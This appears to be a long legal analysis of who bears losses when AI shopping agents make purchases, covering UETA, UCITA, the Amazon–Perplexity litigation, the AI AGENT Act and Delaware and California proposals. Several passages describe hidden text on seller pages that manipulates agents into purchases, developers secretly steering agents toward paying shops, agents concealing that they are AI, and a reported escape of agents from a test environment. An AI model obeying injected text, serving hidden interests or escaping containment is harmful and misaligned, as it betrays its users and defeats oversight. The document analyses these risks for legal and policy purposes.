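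Buyers could gain too. Braucher criticized UCITA because nobody can compare terms that arrive after payment. If shops publish their terms in advance and the user cares enough to ask, an agent could read the terms of ten shops before buying and avoid the worst. But the ability to read also creates a new weakness, because a dishonest seller could hide text on a page that steers the agent towards a purchase. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* warns that AI agents remain vulnerable to adversarial manipulation. A test that checks only whether the program could read the terms would not catch the hidden text.

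### The case for new legal infrastructure

Bridget McCormack, who heads the American Arbitration Association, and David Hoffman, a contracts professor at the University of Pennsylvania, think courts will handle disputes over AI agents' deals badly. The association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* summarises their 2026 paper, *Agentic Commerce Needs Legal Infrastructure, and The Courts Are Coming*. They argue that online shopping became reliable because people were central to consent, accountability and enforcement, and that deals between programs remove much of that human role. They expect judges to apply doctrines not designed for autonomous software, with results that are likely to be costly, fragmented and unpredictable. They want the companies building these systems, and the institutions that support them, to design the missing rules before courts make them through lawsuits.

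Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026), a note on an interview with the two, lists specific concerns. The parties may be unable to prove afterwards what an agent agreed to. Ratification, the rule that a person who accepts the benefits of an unauthorised deal adopts it, could commit companies to contracts their agents negotiated. One error repeated over thousands or millions of purchases could also lead to a class action.

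The concern about proof is the most persuasive. A click on "I agree" leaves a simple record at a known moment. FBT Gibbons' *Contracting by Agent* describes how agreement may now be spread across the user's first instruction, her standing settings, the platform's permissions, the agent's purchase, the seller's display of terms and the payment. A court has to decide which of those steps mattered before it can say what the contract contains. But the law firm also warns against exaggeration, since courts will still ask whether the seller presented its terms reasonably and whether somebody showed assent.

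The prediction of chaos is harder to assess. Nimmer made much the same argument for UCITA in 2000, saying that unclear software law was very costly, but the software industry grew anyway while judges worked out the rules. Those rules tended to favour publishers, so a slow case-by-case process can be good for commerce and still disappoint customers. Hoffman observes that courts have adapted old doctrines to new technologies one case at a time, but the interview did not settle whether that will be enough for AI agents.

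McCormack's organisation, the American Arbitration Association, also has an interest in the answer because it sells arbitration, and the interview covered arbitration's growing importance for automated commerce. Its *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* introduces the Legal Context Protocol, the association's own technical standard, meant to let agents find and verify the legal terms of a deal. The standard could help a lot with the problem of proof, but it cannot show whether an agent understood its user correctly or had permission to buy, which are the questions in most of Proskauer's examples.

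### The company that supplies the agent

UETA's drafters in 1999 pictured two parties, each with its own machine. An ordinary purchase by an AI agent involves at least one other company, and often several. *AI Agents are not ready* distinguishes the company that trains the model, the one that hosts it and the one that builds the agent around it. UETA does not mention any of them. Its comment treats the program as a tool of the person who uses it, but a household that subscribes to a shopping assistant can neither inspect that tool nor change how it works.

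The supplier may also have its own interests. The Regulatory Review describes how a developer could use settings hidden from the user to make a shopping agent favour shops that share revenue with the developer. Proskauer raises a similar possibility and notes that the terms for early agent products disclaimed responsibility for the product's actions and required users to cover claims arising from those actions. So the company with the most control over the agent can steer a purchase and use its contract to stay out of any resulting dispute. The car maker's computer posed no such conflict of interest, because only the car maker gave it instructions.

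### Amazon against Perplexity

American judges have so far dealt with the problem of the missing supplier mainly in a lawsuit about computer hacking. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant that can shop on Amazon. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions back. Only the browser on the user's machine communicates with Amazon.

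Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise the product to use Amazon's store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) adds that Perplexity declined to include a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation, and a similar California statute.

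In March 2026 the trial court granted Amazon an injunction. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that, under the court's reasoning, once a website forbids AI agents, continued access may be unlawful even if the account holder has given her agent permission. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, soon put the order on hold, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

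On 4 August 2026 the appeals court cancelled the injunction. The federal statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the judges read that word as meaning a person. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) quotes them calling the assistant, however advanced, "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On their reading, the user accessed Amazon with the assistant's help. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

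The ruling fits DeMott's position closely, and UETA's definition of a person, which lists individuals, companies and other legal or commercial entities, would support the same conclusion. But the ruling does not settle who is responsible for an AI agent's purchases. The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left open Perplexity's possible liability in other contexts. They also relied on the product's design, and Ropes & Gray thinks the result might be different for an agent that contacted a shop directly from its developer's servers.

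The outcome is odd for the supplier because Perplexity's servers chose where the assistant went next, but its customer counted legally as the one acting. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman suggests that a provider will become the legally relevant actor if it crosses a line that nobody has yet defined. He expects inconsistent rulings and high legal costs while courts work out where that line is. He also asks whether Amazon could now sue the users.

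In a footnote, the judges said their decision did not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the trial court agrees, the factual basis of the August ruling may be weaker than it looked.

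Over the same weekend Amazon blocked Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta. Users saw a notice that continued access by an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon says agents should operate openly and respect a shop's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps should with restaurants. It also says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at launch that Muse cannot see passwords. Amazon also has a commercial reason for its position, as it complains that agents bypass the personalised recommendations on its pages.

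Amazon's customers accepted those conditions as most people accept standard terms, without thinking much about AI agents. If the assistant is only a tool, the shopper who used it is in breach. A rule that protects developers from hacking claims can therefore leave their customers exposed to contract claims, although Amazon would probably rather close an account than sue a shopper.

An agent that conceals being an AI may also harm its user when something goes wrong. If the order for 101 two-packs looks as though a person typed it, the shop can say it had no reason to suspect a misread instruction. If the agent identifies itself and sends its spending limit, the shop has such a reason. The Future of Privacy Forum describes protocols that can send these limits to sellers. A shop that received the $100 limit along with an order for £250 shoes would find it very hard to claim it had not known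 of the mistake.

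## What do current proposals on AI agents decide, and what do they leave out?

Amazon and Perplexity are still in court partly because no American statute makes clear whether an online shop may turn away a customer's AI agent. The AI AGENT Act, a bill in the US Senate, would require platforms of Amazon's size to admit agents that meet certain conditions. Those agents would owe their users duties that no contract could remove. The bill does not settle whether a user must pay for something her agent ordered by mistake.

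Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, published a discussion draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July. The section numbers and quotations here come from the June draft. The wording probably changed little, since the official Senate record of the introduced bill gives the same length, 25 pages, and lists the same federal statutes. The record names Warner as the only sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Commerce Committee. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

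### A right to send an agent

Section 3(a) lets each user of a large online platform appoint one or more "custodial user agents" as her authorised representative. A custodial user agent is software that she has expressly authorised to deal with the platform in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". It could buy things, post messages and change account settings "on the same terms as a user", but it would get no more access than she has.

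The platform would have to maintain an interface for these agents on fair and non-discriminatory terms. If it offered its own agent, it would have to give competing agents functionally equivalent access. It could charge for unusually heavy use. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Mark Warner's office gives the example of an agent that checks a product's price thousands of times an hour.

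Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, traces the idea to telephone law. In 1968 federal regulators required the landline monopoly to let customers attach other companies' equipment, and a 1996 statute let people keep their number when they changed phone companies. Warner proposed a similar rule for social media in 2019 that would have let users move their data to competing services, but Congress did not pass the bill.

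A platform could still refuse an agent whose provider has not registered with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one that repeatedly facilitates fraud, or one whose user has withdrawn consent. It could also refuse an agent that fails its privacy and security standards. It would have to file those standards with the FTC, explain each refusal and give the provider time to fix the problem. The draft sets that period at 14 days, with the number in brackets to mark it as provisional.

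The provider could appeal to the FTC, which may overturn a refusal that is arbitrary, capricious or unsupported by the information the platform submitted. That test is lenient towards the platform, so security standards would probably become the main way of keeping agents out. Amazon complains that agents skip its recommendations, which would not be a valid ground for refusal, and that Meta's Muse stores customers' login details, which might be.

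Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm that analysed the introduced bill, points out that the bill assumes agents will enter through a separate "door". It does not address an agent that operates the user's own browser and looks to the platform like the user, which is how Perplexity's assistant shops on Amazon. The bill would therefore give Perplexity a new way into Amazon without settling whether its current way is lawful. It could also leave some users unprotected. An agent that hides what it is does not act in a "transparent" manner, so its maker could argue that it is not a custodial user agent and owes none of the duties.

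It is also unclear whether a business counts as a user. The heading of section 3(a) and the sponsor's summary refer to individuals, while Senator Mark Warner's office, in *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), says that customers may be "individuals or businesses". The operative text says "each end user", so a dentist who buys gloves for her practice on a large marketplace probably qualifies. UCITA limited its defence for typing errors to consumers, which excluded people like her. A one-line definition of "end user" would remove the ambiguity.

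### Fifty million customers

The bill applies to a platform with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any one month of the past twelve. A retailer that exceeds 50 million only in December would still be covered the following November. Covered businesses include social media, electronic commerce, personal finance and AI services, so the owner of a popular chatbot might have to give its competitors' agents access. The draft does not specify whether users of a free service count as customers.

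The European Union's Digital Markets Act also places access duties on a few very large companies, which it calls gatekeepers. Goodman thinks the American bill takes the same approach and expects it to be difficult, because the EU has found its interoperability rules hard to enforce against Meta and Apple.

A size threshold makes sense for the duty to admit agents, since a small shop could hardly afford to build an interface for them. It makes less sense for the duties that agents owe their users, who lose the same money wherever the agent shops. The draft defines a custodial user agent by its authority to deal with a *large* platform, so an assistant that shops only at small retailers would owe no duties under the bill. The bill is less clear about an assistant that uses both. If it spends £250 on running shoes at a small British shop, despite a limit of $100, its provider could argue that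 the duties cover only what it does on large platforms. The user could reasonably reply that the list of duties refers to her "electronic commerce decisions" without limiting them to large platforms.

The enforcement clause leaves another gap. The Federal Trade Commission Act generally keeps the FTC from acting against banks, airlines and telephone carriers. The draft lifts that restriction for telephone carriers, an industry that won an exclusion from UCITA, but does not mention banks or airlines. A very large bank might therefore have a duty to admit agents, but the FTC could not enforce it. The heading of the clause also mentions non-profit organisations, but the text below it does not.

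### Duties that no contract can remove

The duties in section 3(g) resemble those of a human agent. A custodial user agent may not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause her reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against her directions or reasonable expectations. It must act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person. It must keep real-time records of what it does for her and show her them on request. It may not pass its authority to another company's AI system unless she has specifically allowed this, and that system then owes her the same duties.

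These duties would cover most of the mistaken purchases that Proskauer imagined. Buying 101 two-packs of dog food for a user who asked for two boxes goes against her directions, and booking a room in Queens for a conference in lower Manhattan probably goes against her reasonable expectations. The ban on acting against directions does not depend on carelessness, so even a well-built agent would breach it by misreading a message. The user has the better reading here because the draft lists this ban separately from the prudent-person standard, though providers would no doubt argue that the standard governs everything else.

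Section 3(g)(3) bars anyone from waiving, limiting or modifying the duties by contract, by terms of service "or by any form of user consent". A provider also cannot use inconsistent fine print to lower what the user may reasonably expect. UCITA gave publishers much more freedom, since a licence could state which customer breaches were serious. The bill also goes further than UETA, which protects only a few rights from waiver, and further than article 8 of the 2024 Model Law, which the parties can exclude.

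Such a strict rule prevents a user from agreeing to a conflict of interest even if she understands it and wants the cheaper service. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the duties could push providers away from behavioural advertising and towards subscriptions, flat fees or sponsorship by businesses. People who can't afford a subscription would lose most from that change.

Warner's office says that providers could still show advertising based on context and might earn commission on sales, as long as the agent does not put the user's interests second. But the bill forbids using the user's data "for advertising", and a user's request for running shoes is data linked to that user. An advertisement for running shoes that responds only to that request might break the rule. The sponsor's summary has no legal force, just as UCITA's official comments had none, so any permission for contextual advertising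 should be in the bill itself.

### Registration, certification and enforcement

A provider would have to register with the FTC before its agents could use a platform's interface. The FTC may allow registration by self-attestation, in which the provider declares that it complies. The FTC or an approved certification body must then evaluate the registration within 180 days. The draft does not say whether the agent may work in the meantime. Allowing it to work could let an unexamined agent handle purchases for six months, while making it wait could leave a start-up without customers for that time.

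A person who runs an agent only for himself also counts as a provider. A hobbyist who installs free software on his own computer and uses it on a large marketplace would have to register with a federal agency and would owe himself a duty of loyalty that he could not waive.

Independent bodies could certify that an agent meets the duties. Certification would create a rebuttable presumption of compliance, so the FTC would treat a certified agent as compliant unless evidence showed otherwise. UETA's drafters rejected similar presumptions for secure signatures. The presumption for agents would help large providers most, since they can most easily pay for certification, but it would also give them a reason to accept regular inspection.

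The certifiers' independence would matter a great deal. The FTC could not approve a certifier that a single provider or platform owns, or that gets most of its revenue from one. A certifier that received a third of its revenue from each of three large providers would pass this test, even though all its revenue would come from companies it inspects.

The enforcement section treats a breach as an unfair or deceptive practice and counts each affected user as a separate violation when the FTC sets a fine. If an agent steered 10,000 shoppers to a shop for a hidden commission, that would count as 10,000 violations. Users and platforms could complain to the FTC, but the draft gives users no right to sue.

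The draft is less clear about who commits a violation. It places most of the duties on the agent, which is software and can't pay a fine. The provider must take "reasonable measures" to make its agents comply, and a "pattern or practice" of violations counts as the provider's own violation. A single wrong order may therefore have no consequence for a provider whose precautions were reasonable. Yet section 3(e) directs the FTC to write rules for removing any provider whose agent "has violated" the duties, which could mean a single violation. UETA avoided this confusion by treating the program as a tool of the person behind it. Placing the duties directly on the provider would fix the problem.

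### When is the user bound?

Agency law covers what an agent owes the person it acts for and when its acts bind that person to third parties. The bill adopts much of the law on the agent's duties but almost none of the law on when its acts are binding. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill would move towards treating AI agents as intermediaries rather than mere tools, but it does not address when an agent can legally bind its user under contract, payment or electronic-transactions law.

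State law would therefore still decide whether an agent's order binds its user. The bill overrides state law only where the two are inconsistent, and nothing in it conflicts with UETA's rule that a program's order is the act of the person who uses it, so the bill's silence favours sellers. In the law firm's example, a woman asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than she expected. She might be able to show that her agent broke its duty, but she would still have an ordinary contract with the hotel unless she could get out of it on some other ground.

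The bill requires a custodial user agent to have "scope-limited" authority, so she could try to argue that a booking beyond that scope was never hers. The platform would reply that it had no reason to doubt the order and that the bill made the agent her authorised representative. Who wins might depend on what information the platform receives through the interface. The draft calls for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, to find or write open protocols for delegation credentials with limited scope. A platform that accepted an order above a spending limit shown in the credentials would have a weak case, but it would have a strong one if the credentials showed only that the agent was genuine.

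For losses from error, section 4(g) sets up a working group of nine federal agencies to develop proposals for preventing harm from agents that act through "fraud, misuse, or genuine mistake". This limited task covers harm to "businesses and the Government" but does not mention users. The draft bill requires the group to be set up within 180 days of enactment but sets no deadline for its proposals. Davis Wright Tremaine says the bill does not address how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should share losses, and lists cases that will raise the question, such as ambiguous instructions, software errors and hidden text that manipulates the agent.

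### Goodman's doubts

Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, approves of the bill's aim. She describes the bill as a ban on "double agents", which look like the user's assistant but work for the platform. If a shopper let Amazon's Alexa buy things for her, Amazon would have to make sure Alexa served her interests. But Goodman thinks the technical means to enforce this do not yet exist, which is "probably why this is a discussion draft". Warner introduced the bill eight days after her article appeared.

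Her main concern is auditing. A reliable record of an agent's goals and reasoning could show that it had worked for somebody else, but AI systems do not yet reliably explain their reasoning. When several agents deal with each other, it may be impossible to trace a bad result to one of them.

The draft's record-keeping duty requires less than this, because it covers only "actions taken". Logging the pages opened and orders placed is ordinary engineering. The log would show that an agent looked at cheaper shoes and bought the £250 pair, but not that it did so because of a secret payment from the shop. Goodman's objection is therefore stronger against the duty of loyalty than against the duty to keep records. Even on loyalty, the FTC could look for the payment in the company's contracts and accounts, as it might with a human broker. Users' right to have their records deleted could be a more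 practical problem, because the deleted log may be the only evidence of what went wrong.

She also doubts that an agent can always tell what its user wants. Shoppers care about price and quality, but also about status, ethics and looks, and an agent often has to guess how much each matters. In a single purchase, a mistaken guess may look the same as favouritism. Over thousands of purchases it should be possible to tell them apart, since honest mistakes would not keep favouring shops that pay the provider.

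Goodman also thinks that the registration scheme assumes more independence than the FTC now has, because the Supreme Court in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) upheld the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. The FTC would decide which agents may operate and hear appeals from those that platforms reject, so a politically favoured company could benefit from both kinds of decision. Certification bodies would reduce this risk only a little, because the FTC chooses them.

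Goodman argues that weak technology is no reason to wait, because Congress could use legal requirements to push the development of auditing if it also gave the responsible institutions enough capacity. The draft's timetable would be demanding for those institutions. Platforms would have to publish interface documentation within 120 days of enactment, but the FTC's authentication rules and NIST's standards would not be due until day 180.

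### The case for repairing older rules

Clemens (2026) has the opposite worry in *Agentic Commerce is Coming, but Regulation Meant for Humans Will Slow It Down*. He wrote it for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, in March, before the bill existed. He thinks AI agents will save consumers time and help businesses manage supplies, and that courts can apply most existing law to them. In his view, the obstacle is a small number of federal rules that assume a human buyer.

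Regulation E lets consumers dispute errors in electronic payments. A customer who gives her agent her login details has presumably authorised its payments, so Clemens fears she would lose her right to dispute a wrong order. He wants the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to add a consumer protection by saying that using an agent does not waive all of a customer's rights to have errors corrected.

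His other examples concern companies. Healthcare, food and financial firms often work under procurement rules that assume a person approved each purchase. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires executives of public companies to certify their internal financial controls. Nobody has told them whether an AI purchasing agent's settings count as such a control, or whether its logs count as evidence.

Clemens is only partly right that uncertainty will slow the trade. OpenAI and Amazon launched purchasing features without waiting for regulators, but many agents still stop for the user's approval because of the risk of cancelled sales. His method also has an advantage over Warner's, since an agency can usually amend one regulation more easily than Congress can pass a new statute.

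Clemens's repairs would not cover everything in Warner's bill, however. A clearer Regulation E would not stop an agent from favouring shops that pay its maker, nor would it get a small developer's agent into a large marketplace. The two approaches would work well together, and the payment rule covers a loss that the bill does not.

### Delaware's company run by software

Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, is considering a more radical idea, a new kind of company that an AI agent would manage from day to day. The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a 36-page draft dated 2 June, would create the "artificial intelligence company". It would also create a regulatory sandbox, a controlled programme in which officials test new businesses under relaxed rules. Spotlight Delaware reports that legislators will probably not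 see the bill until 2027. To pass, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members in each house.

According to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026), the company could own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. Its single member, a person or an organisation, would have to keep it adequately funded. The member would normally not have to pay the company's debts, but would lose that protection by underfunding the company or using it for fraud or wilful violations of law.

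This gives a clear answer to the question that Warner's bill leaves open. The program does not become a legal person, but the company around it is one and must honour the contracts. Suppose one of these companies has $50,000 and its agent orders $400,000 of steel by mistake. If the contract stands, the supplier will recover no more than $50,000 unless it proves that the member kept too little money in the business. An ordinary limited company limits recovery in the same way. But an AI agent can run up obligations overnight, before the member can add capital, and a court would have to decide afterwards how much capital would have been adequate.

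Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay, who runs the legal software company Norm Ai, defended the plan in Fortune (2026), arguing that a recognised legal identity gives victims "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". Victims can collect damages only if that target has money, so the funding rule matters more than the legal identity. They also note that the modern corporation and the public benefit corporation both faced opposition before they were widely adopted. UCITA's defenders wrongly expected it to follow the same path, based on the history of the Uniform Commercial Code.

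Norm Ai leads the partnership developing the proposal, and Delaware wants to protect its position as the leading state for forming companies, so both have a stake in its success. PYMNTS reports that the committee overseeing the sandbox would include the attorney general and outside experts, who could act as a check. The committee would also include the chief justice of the state's Supreme Court, which might later hear appeals about the same companies.

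The plan could affect people outside Delaware. American states generally respect the limited liability of companies formed elsewhere, so a supplier in Ohio could end up with a customer whose owner Delaware law protects. UCITA reached other states in a similar way, and four of them passed bomb-shelter laws in response.

### Blaming the machine

California chose a much narrower rule. Its Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the system did so autonomously. This rules out the argument that Air Canada tried with its chatbot. Defendants may still dispute what caused the harm, or argue that nobody could have foreseen it or that somebody else was partly at fault.

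The California rule bars both the user and the developer from arguing in their defence that the software acted on its own, but it does not divide the loss between them. A shopper who sued her agent's provider over the £250 shoes would not have to answer that argument, though she would still have to deal with the disclaimers in the provider's terms.

Congress may override such state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that would place a duty of care on AI companies and displace state AI laws. Whether the draft would displace the California rule depends on how the final text defines an AI law. UETA is probably safer because it covers electronic transactions in general.

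Recent debate in Congress has focused on attacks rather than purchases. Davis Wright Tremaine describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Warner cited it when he introduced his bills, although those agents were not acting for customers and a law on shopping assistants would not have stopped them. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley promised a bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by AI agents, which puts him at odds with much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). A mistaken purchase is much less alarming, which may be why Congress has left the cost of such mistakes to a working group.

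### Private rules and slower bodies

Neither Warner's bill nor the California law specifies when an agent must be able to see a seller's terms. The American Arbitration Association's Legal Context Protocol addresses that problem without a statute. If sellers used it, an agent could read the terms before paying, an opportunity UCITA never guaranteed human customers.

But the protocol leaves the content of the terms to the seller, and a seller with bad terms has little reason to publish them clearly unless agents refuse to buy otherwise. The association would also gain if the published terms sent disputes to it. Warner's bill could reduce this dependence on a private standard. It calls for open protocols from NIST, free of licence fees, that cover agents' identity, the limits of their authority and records of their actions. Adding contract terms to that list would be a small change.

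The European Law Institute, a private body similar to the American Law Institute (ALI), has worked on principles for digital assistants that make contracts for consumers. The principles treat the assistant's purchase as the consumer's own and keep ordinary consumer law in force. Under them, traders should not obstruct assistants, and suppliers of assistants should disclose conflicts of interest. Disclosure is milder than Warner's ban because it would let a shopper knowingly accept an assistant that earns commission, but most shoppers would probably click past the notice. The principles do not bind anyone unless legislators or courts adopt them.

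The Uniform Law Commission (ULC) would be the natural body to settle when an AI agent binds its user, because state contract law governs the question and the ULC wrote UETA. But an act on AI agents begun in early 2027 would probably not reach the states before 2029, and courts will have decided many of the disputes by then.

The table compares the proposals with the earlier texts on five of the choices that divided UCITA's supporters and opponents.

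| Text | Can a contract change it? | Whose act is the purchase? | Who bears an error? | When must terms appear? | Who is outside it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCITA | Mostly | The person who selected the program | That person, with some relief for consumers and for errors between programs | After payment is allowed, with a refund | Film, press, music and telephone companies, from 2000 |
| UETA | Mostly, but not the right to cancel a typing error | The person who uses the program | Mostly left to the law of mistake | Left to other law | Transactions under UCITA, and any that a state adds |
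| 2024 Model Law | Yes, for attribution and unexpected actions | The person who uses the system | Left to other law, with an optional rule on surprises | Left to other law | No group, but consumer law prevails |
| AI AGENT Act, June draft | No, for the agent's duties | Not addressed | Not addressed, except by a working group | Not addressed | Platforms with 50 million American customers or fewer |
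| Delaware draft | Not a contract rule | The AI company | The company, up to its funds; the member if it was underfunded | Not its subject | Companies outside the sandbox |
| California AB 316 | Not addressed | Not addressed | Left to other law, but nobody may blame the AI's autonomy | Not addressed | No developer or user |
| Legal Context Protocol | Voluntary | Not addressed | Not addressed | Before the agent agrees, if the seller publishes them | Anyone who does not adopt it |

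## Who pays when an AI agent orders the wrong thing?

Under the AI AGENT Act, an agent could breach its duty to its user and the seller could still keep the user's money. The older uniform laws are no clearer about who bears such losses until someone applies them to a specific order.

In this invented example, a woman wants a password manager for ten relatives, at $38 a year for each user, or seat. The order that reaches the seller is for 100 seats, so she is charged $3,800 instead of $380. The same thing happens to a ten-person architecture practice in Singapore. Both buy from a large American marketplace that sells the seats itself, and both notice the mistake on the receipt the next morning, before anyone has used a seat.

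The extra zero has four possible causes:

- The buyer types 100 on the seller's site, which shows no confirmation page.
- The buyer types 100 to an AI agent, which orders 100.
- The buyer types 10, and the agent misreads it as 100.
- The buyer types 10, but hidden text on the seller's page tells AI agents to order 100.

The table assumes that each text applies, although no single order could fall under all of them. "Silent" means the text has no rule for the mistake and leaves it to the ordinary law of mistake or fraud. "Disputed" means the wording supports more than one answer.

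| What went wrong | Buyer | UCITA | UETA | UN Convention | 2024 Model Law | AI AGENT Act, June draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer types 100 on the seller's site | Consumer | Can cancel | Can cancel | Excluded | Silent | No agent involved |
| Buyer types 100 on the seller's site | Firm | Silent | Disputed, probably can cancel | Can withdraw the quantity | Silent | No agent involved |
| Buyer types 100 to own agent | Consumer | Disputed | Disputed, probably must pay | Excluded | Silent | Disputed |
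| Buyer types 100 to own agent | Firm | Disputed, probably must pay | Disputed, probably must pay | Silent | Silent | Disputed |
| Agent misreads 10 as 100 | Consumer | Court may grant relief | Disputed, probably must pay | Excluded | Released if the seller should have known (optional rule) | Agent in breach, but the sale stands |
| Agent misreads 10 as 100 | Firm | Court may grant relief | Disputed, probably must pay | Silent | Released if the seller should have known (optional rule) | Disputed |
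| Seller's page misleads the agent | Consumer | Court may grant relief | Silent, but fraud law should help | Excluded | Probably released (optional rule) | Disputed |
| Seller's page misleads the agent | Firm | Court may grant relief | Silent, but fraud law should help | Silent, but fraud law should help | Probably released (optional rule) | Disputed |

### A slip on the seller's site

The woman is safest if she makes the mistake on the seller's own site. Under either American act she can cancel, pay nothing and order ten seats again. But she cannot keep ten seats and return 90, because both acts let her cancel only the whole order. If her relatives had started using their ten seats before she read the receipt, she would probably have lost the right to cancel and would owe the full $3,800.

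A seller could go further and cite the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, whose comments to UETA count mere access to information as a benefit. A seat gives access from the moment of purchase, so on that reading the buyer would lose the right to cancel before she could use it. The better answer is that the comment concerns things a buyer cannot give back, whereas a seller can switch off a seat that nobody has opened. UNCITRAL's note on the Convention also counts access as a benefit, so the practice in Singapore might face the same argument.

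UCITA gives only consumers a right to cancel, so it has no special rule for the practice. UETA gives the right to "the individual" who made the error. Section 14 expressly covers an individual acting for another person, but section 10 does not mention one, so the seller could argue that an office manager's right is not her employer's. That argument should fail, because the office manager owes nothing herself and so has no use for a right to cancel. The Convention avoids the problem by giving the right to the employer. The employer may withdraw only the mistaken part of the order, but if that part is the quantity, the rest is too vague to be a contract, so the whole purchase should fail.

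### A slip typed to the buyer's own agent

If the woman types the same extra zero to an AI agent, her position is much weaker. The Future of Privacy Forum's view that UETA's right to cancel can cover an agent's purchase still has some support, because she made her mistake while dealing with an agent that another company runs.

But section 10 also requires her to notify "the other person" and return what she received to that person. This must be the person whose program she was dealing with. The section therefore makes sense only if the company that runs the program also takes the order and the money, and here the agent's supplier runs the program while the marketplace took both. She could probably cancel if she had typed 100 to the marketplace's own shopping assistant, but because she used an independent agent, she probably has to pay.

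UCITA is more open on this point, because the consumer defence in the Code of Virginia does not specify whose system she must be using. The act also defines an electronic message to include one meant for an "electronic agent", so her instruction to her own agent could qualify. However, section 501.7 binds her to the operations of a program she selected. The seller would also argue that the consumer defence applies only if nobody provided a reasonable way to catch the error. If the agent clicked through a confirmation page on the seller's site, the seller could say that the page was a reasonable way to catch the error, although no person saw it.

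If a consumer mistypes an instruction to her own AI agent, neither the UN Model Law nor the UN Convention covers the mistake. According to UNCITRAL's guide, article 8 of the Model Law does not deal with typing errors because article 14 of the Convention does. But article 14 covers only errors made on another party's system, and it excludes consumers altogether.

It is also unclear whether the agent would have breached its duties under the AI AGENT Act, since it did what she told it. She could argue that a prudent assistant who knew she was buying for ten relatives would have questioned an order for 100.

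### The agent's misreading

When the agent turns 10 into 100, the buyer has done nothing wrong, yet UETA treats her no better and leaves her to the law of mistake. She could try to show that the seller had reason to know of the error, but companies buy 100 seats every day, so the order would stand out only if the seller knew that it came from a household. She could also argue that it would be unconscionable to make her pay $3,420 for seats that nobody opened and that cost the seller almost nothing. A court might reply that she took the risk when she let software shop for her.

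UCITA does better here because its relief for electronic mistakes between two programs covers firms as well as consumers. A judge could cut the order to the ten seats at $380 that the buyer wanted, which none of the other texts clearly allows. Oddly, the practice in Singapore would be better off if its software made the mistake than if its office manager did. But the seller's contract may remove UCITA's relief.

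In a country that enacts the Model Law, the result under article 8 depends on what the seller could see. If the agent sends a $500 spending limit with the $3,800 order, the seller cannot rely on the order. Without such a signal, the buyer probably pays, because UNCITRAL's starting point is that whoever uses a system in trade bears the risk of its output.

Under the U.S. Senate's June draft, the agent would clearly have acted against its user's directions. The draft would not release her from the sale or let her sue, but she might get a refund, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could ask a court to order one. The FTC is unlikely to go to court over one password manager, but it might if a supplier's agents kept adding zeros to orders. For the practice, it is unclear whether a business, let alone a foreign one, counts as an "end user".

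### Text that misleads the agent

Hidden text that tells an agent to order 100 seats is the easiest case to judge, but one of the harder ones to fit into old law. UCITA lets a court grant relief for fraud when two programs make a contract. Elsewhere the buyer would rely on ordinary fraud law, which usually requires that a person believed something false, and here no person read the hidden text. A court could solve this by treating what the agent read as what its user read, which seems fair when the law already treats the agent's order as the user's. Article 8 would also help the buyer, since a seller that planted the text could hardly deny knowing that the buyer did not expect the result.

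The answer is less certain if the seller did something subtler. Its page might fill in "100" as the default quantity and describe it as the most popular choice. Davis Wright Tremaine expects that it will be hard to distinguish persuading an agent from improperly interfering with it. If a stranger hid the instruction in a customer review, the seller would be innocent, and the buyer would be in much the same position as if the agent had misunderstood her.

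### The gap in the error rules

The rights to cancel in UETA and the Convention cover mistakes a person makes while dealing with someone else's program, but not mistakes made by the person's own program. UCITA's relief for electronic mistakes is a partial exception, but only two states have it.

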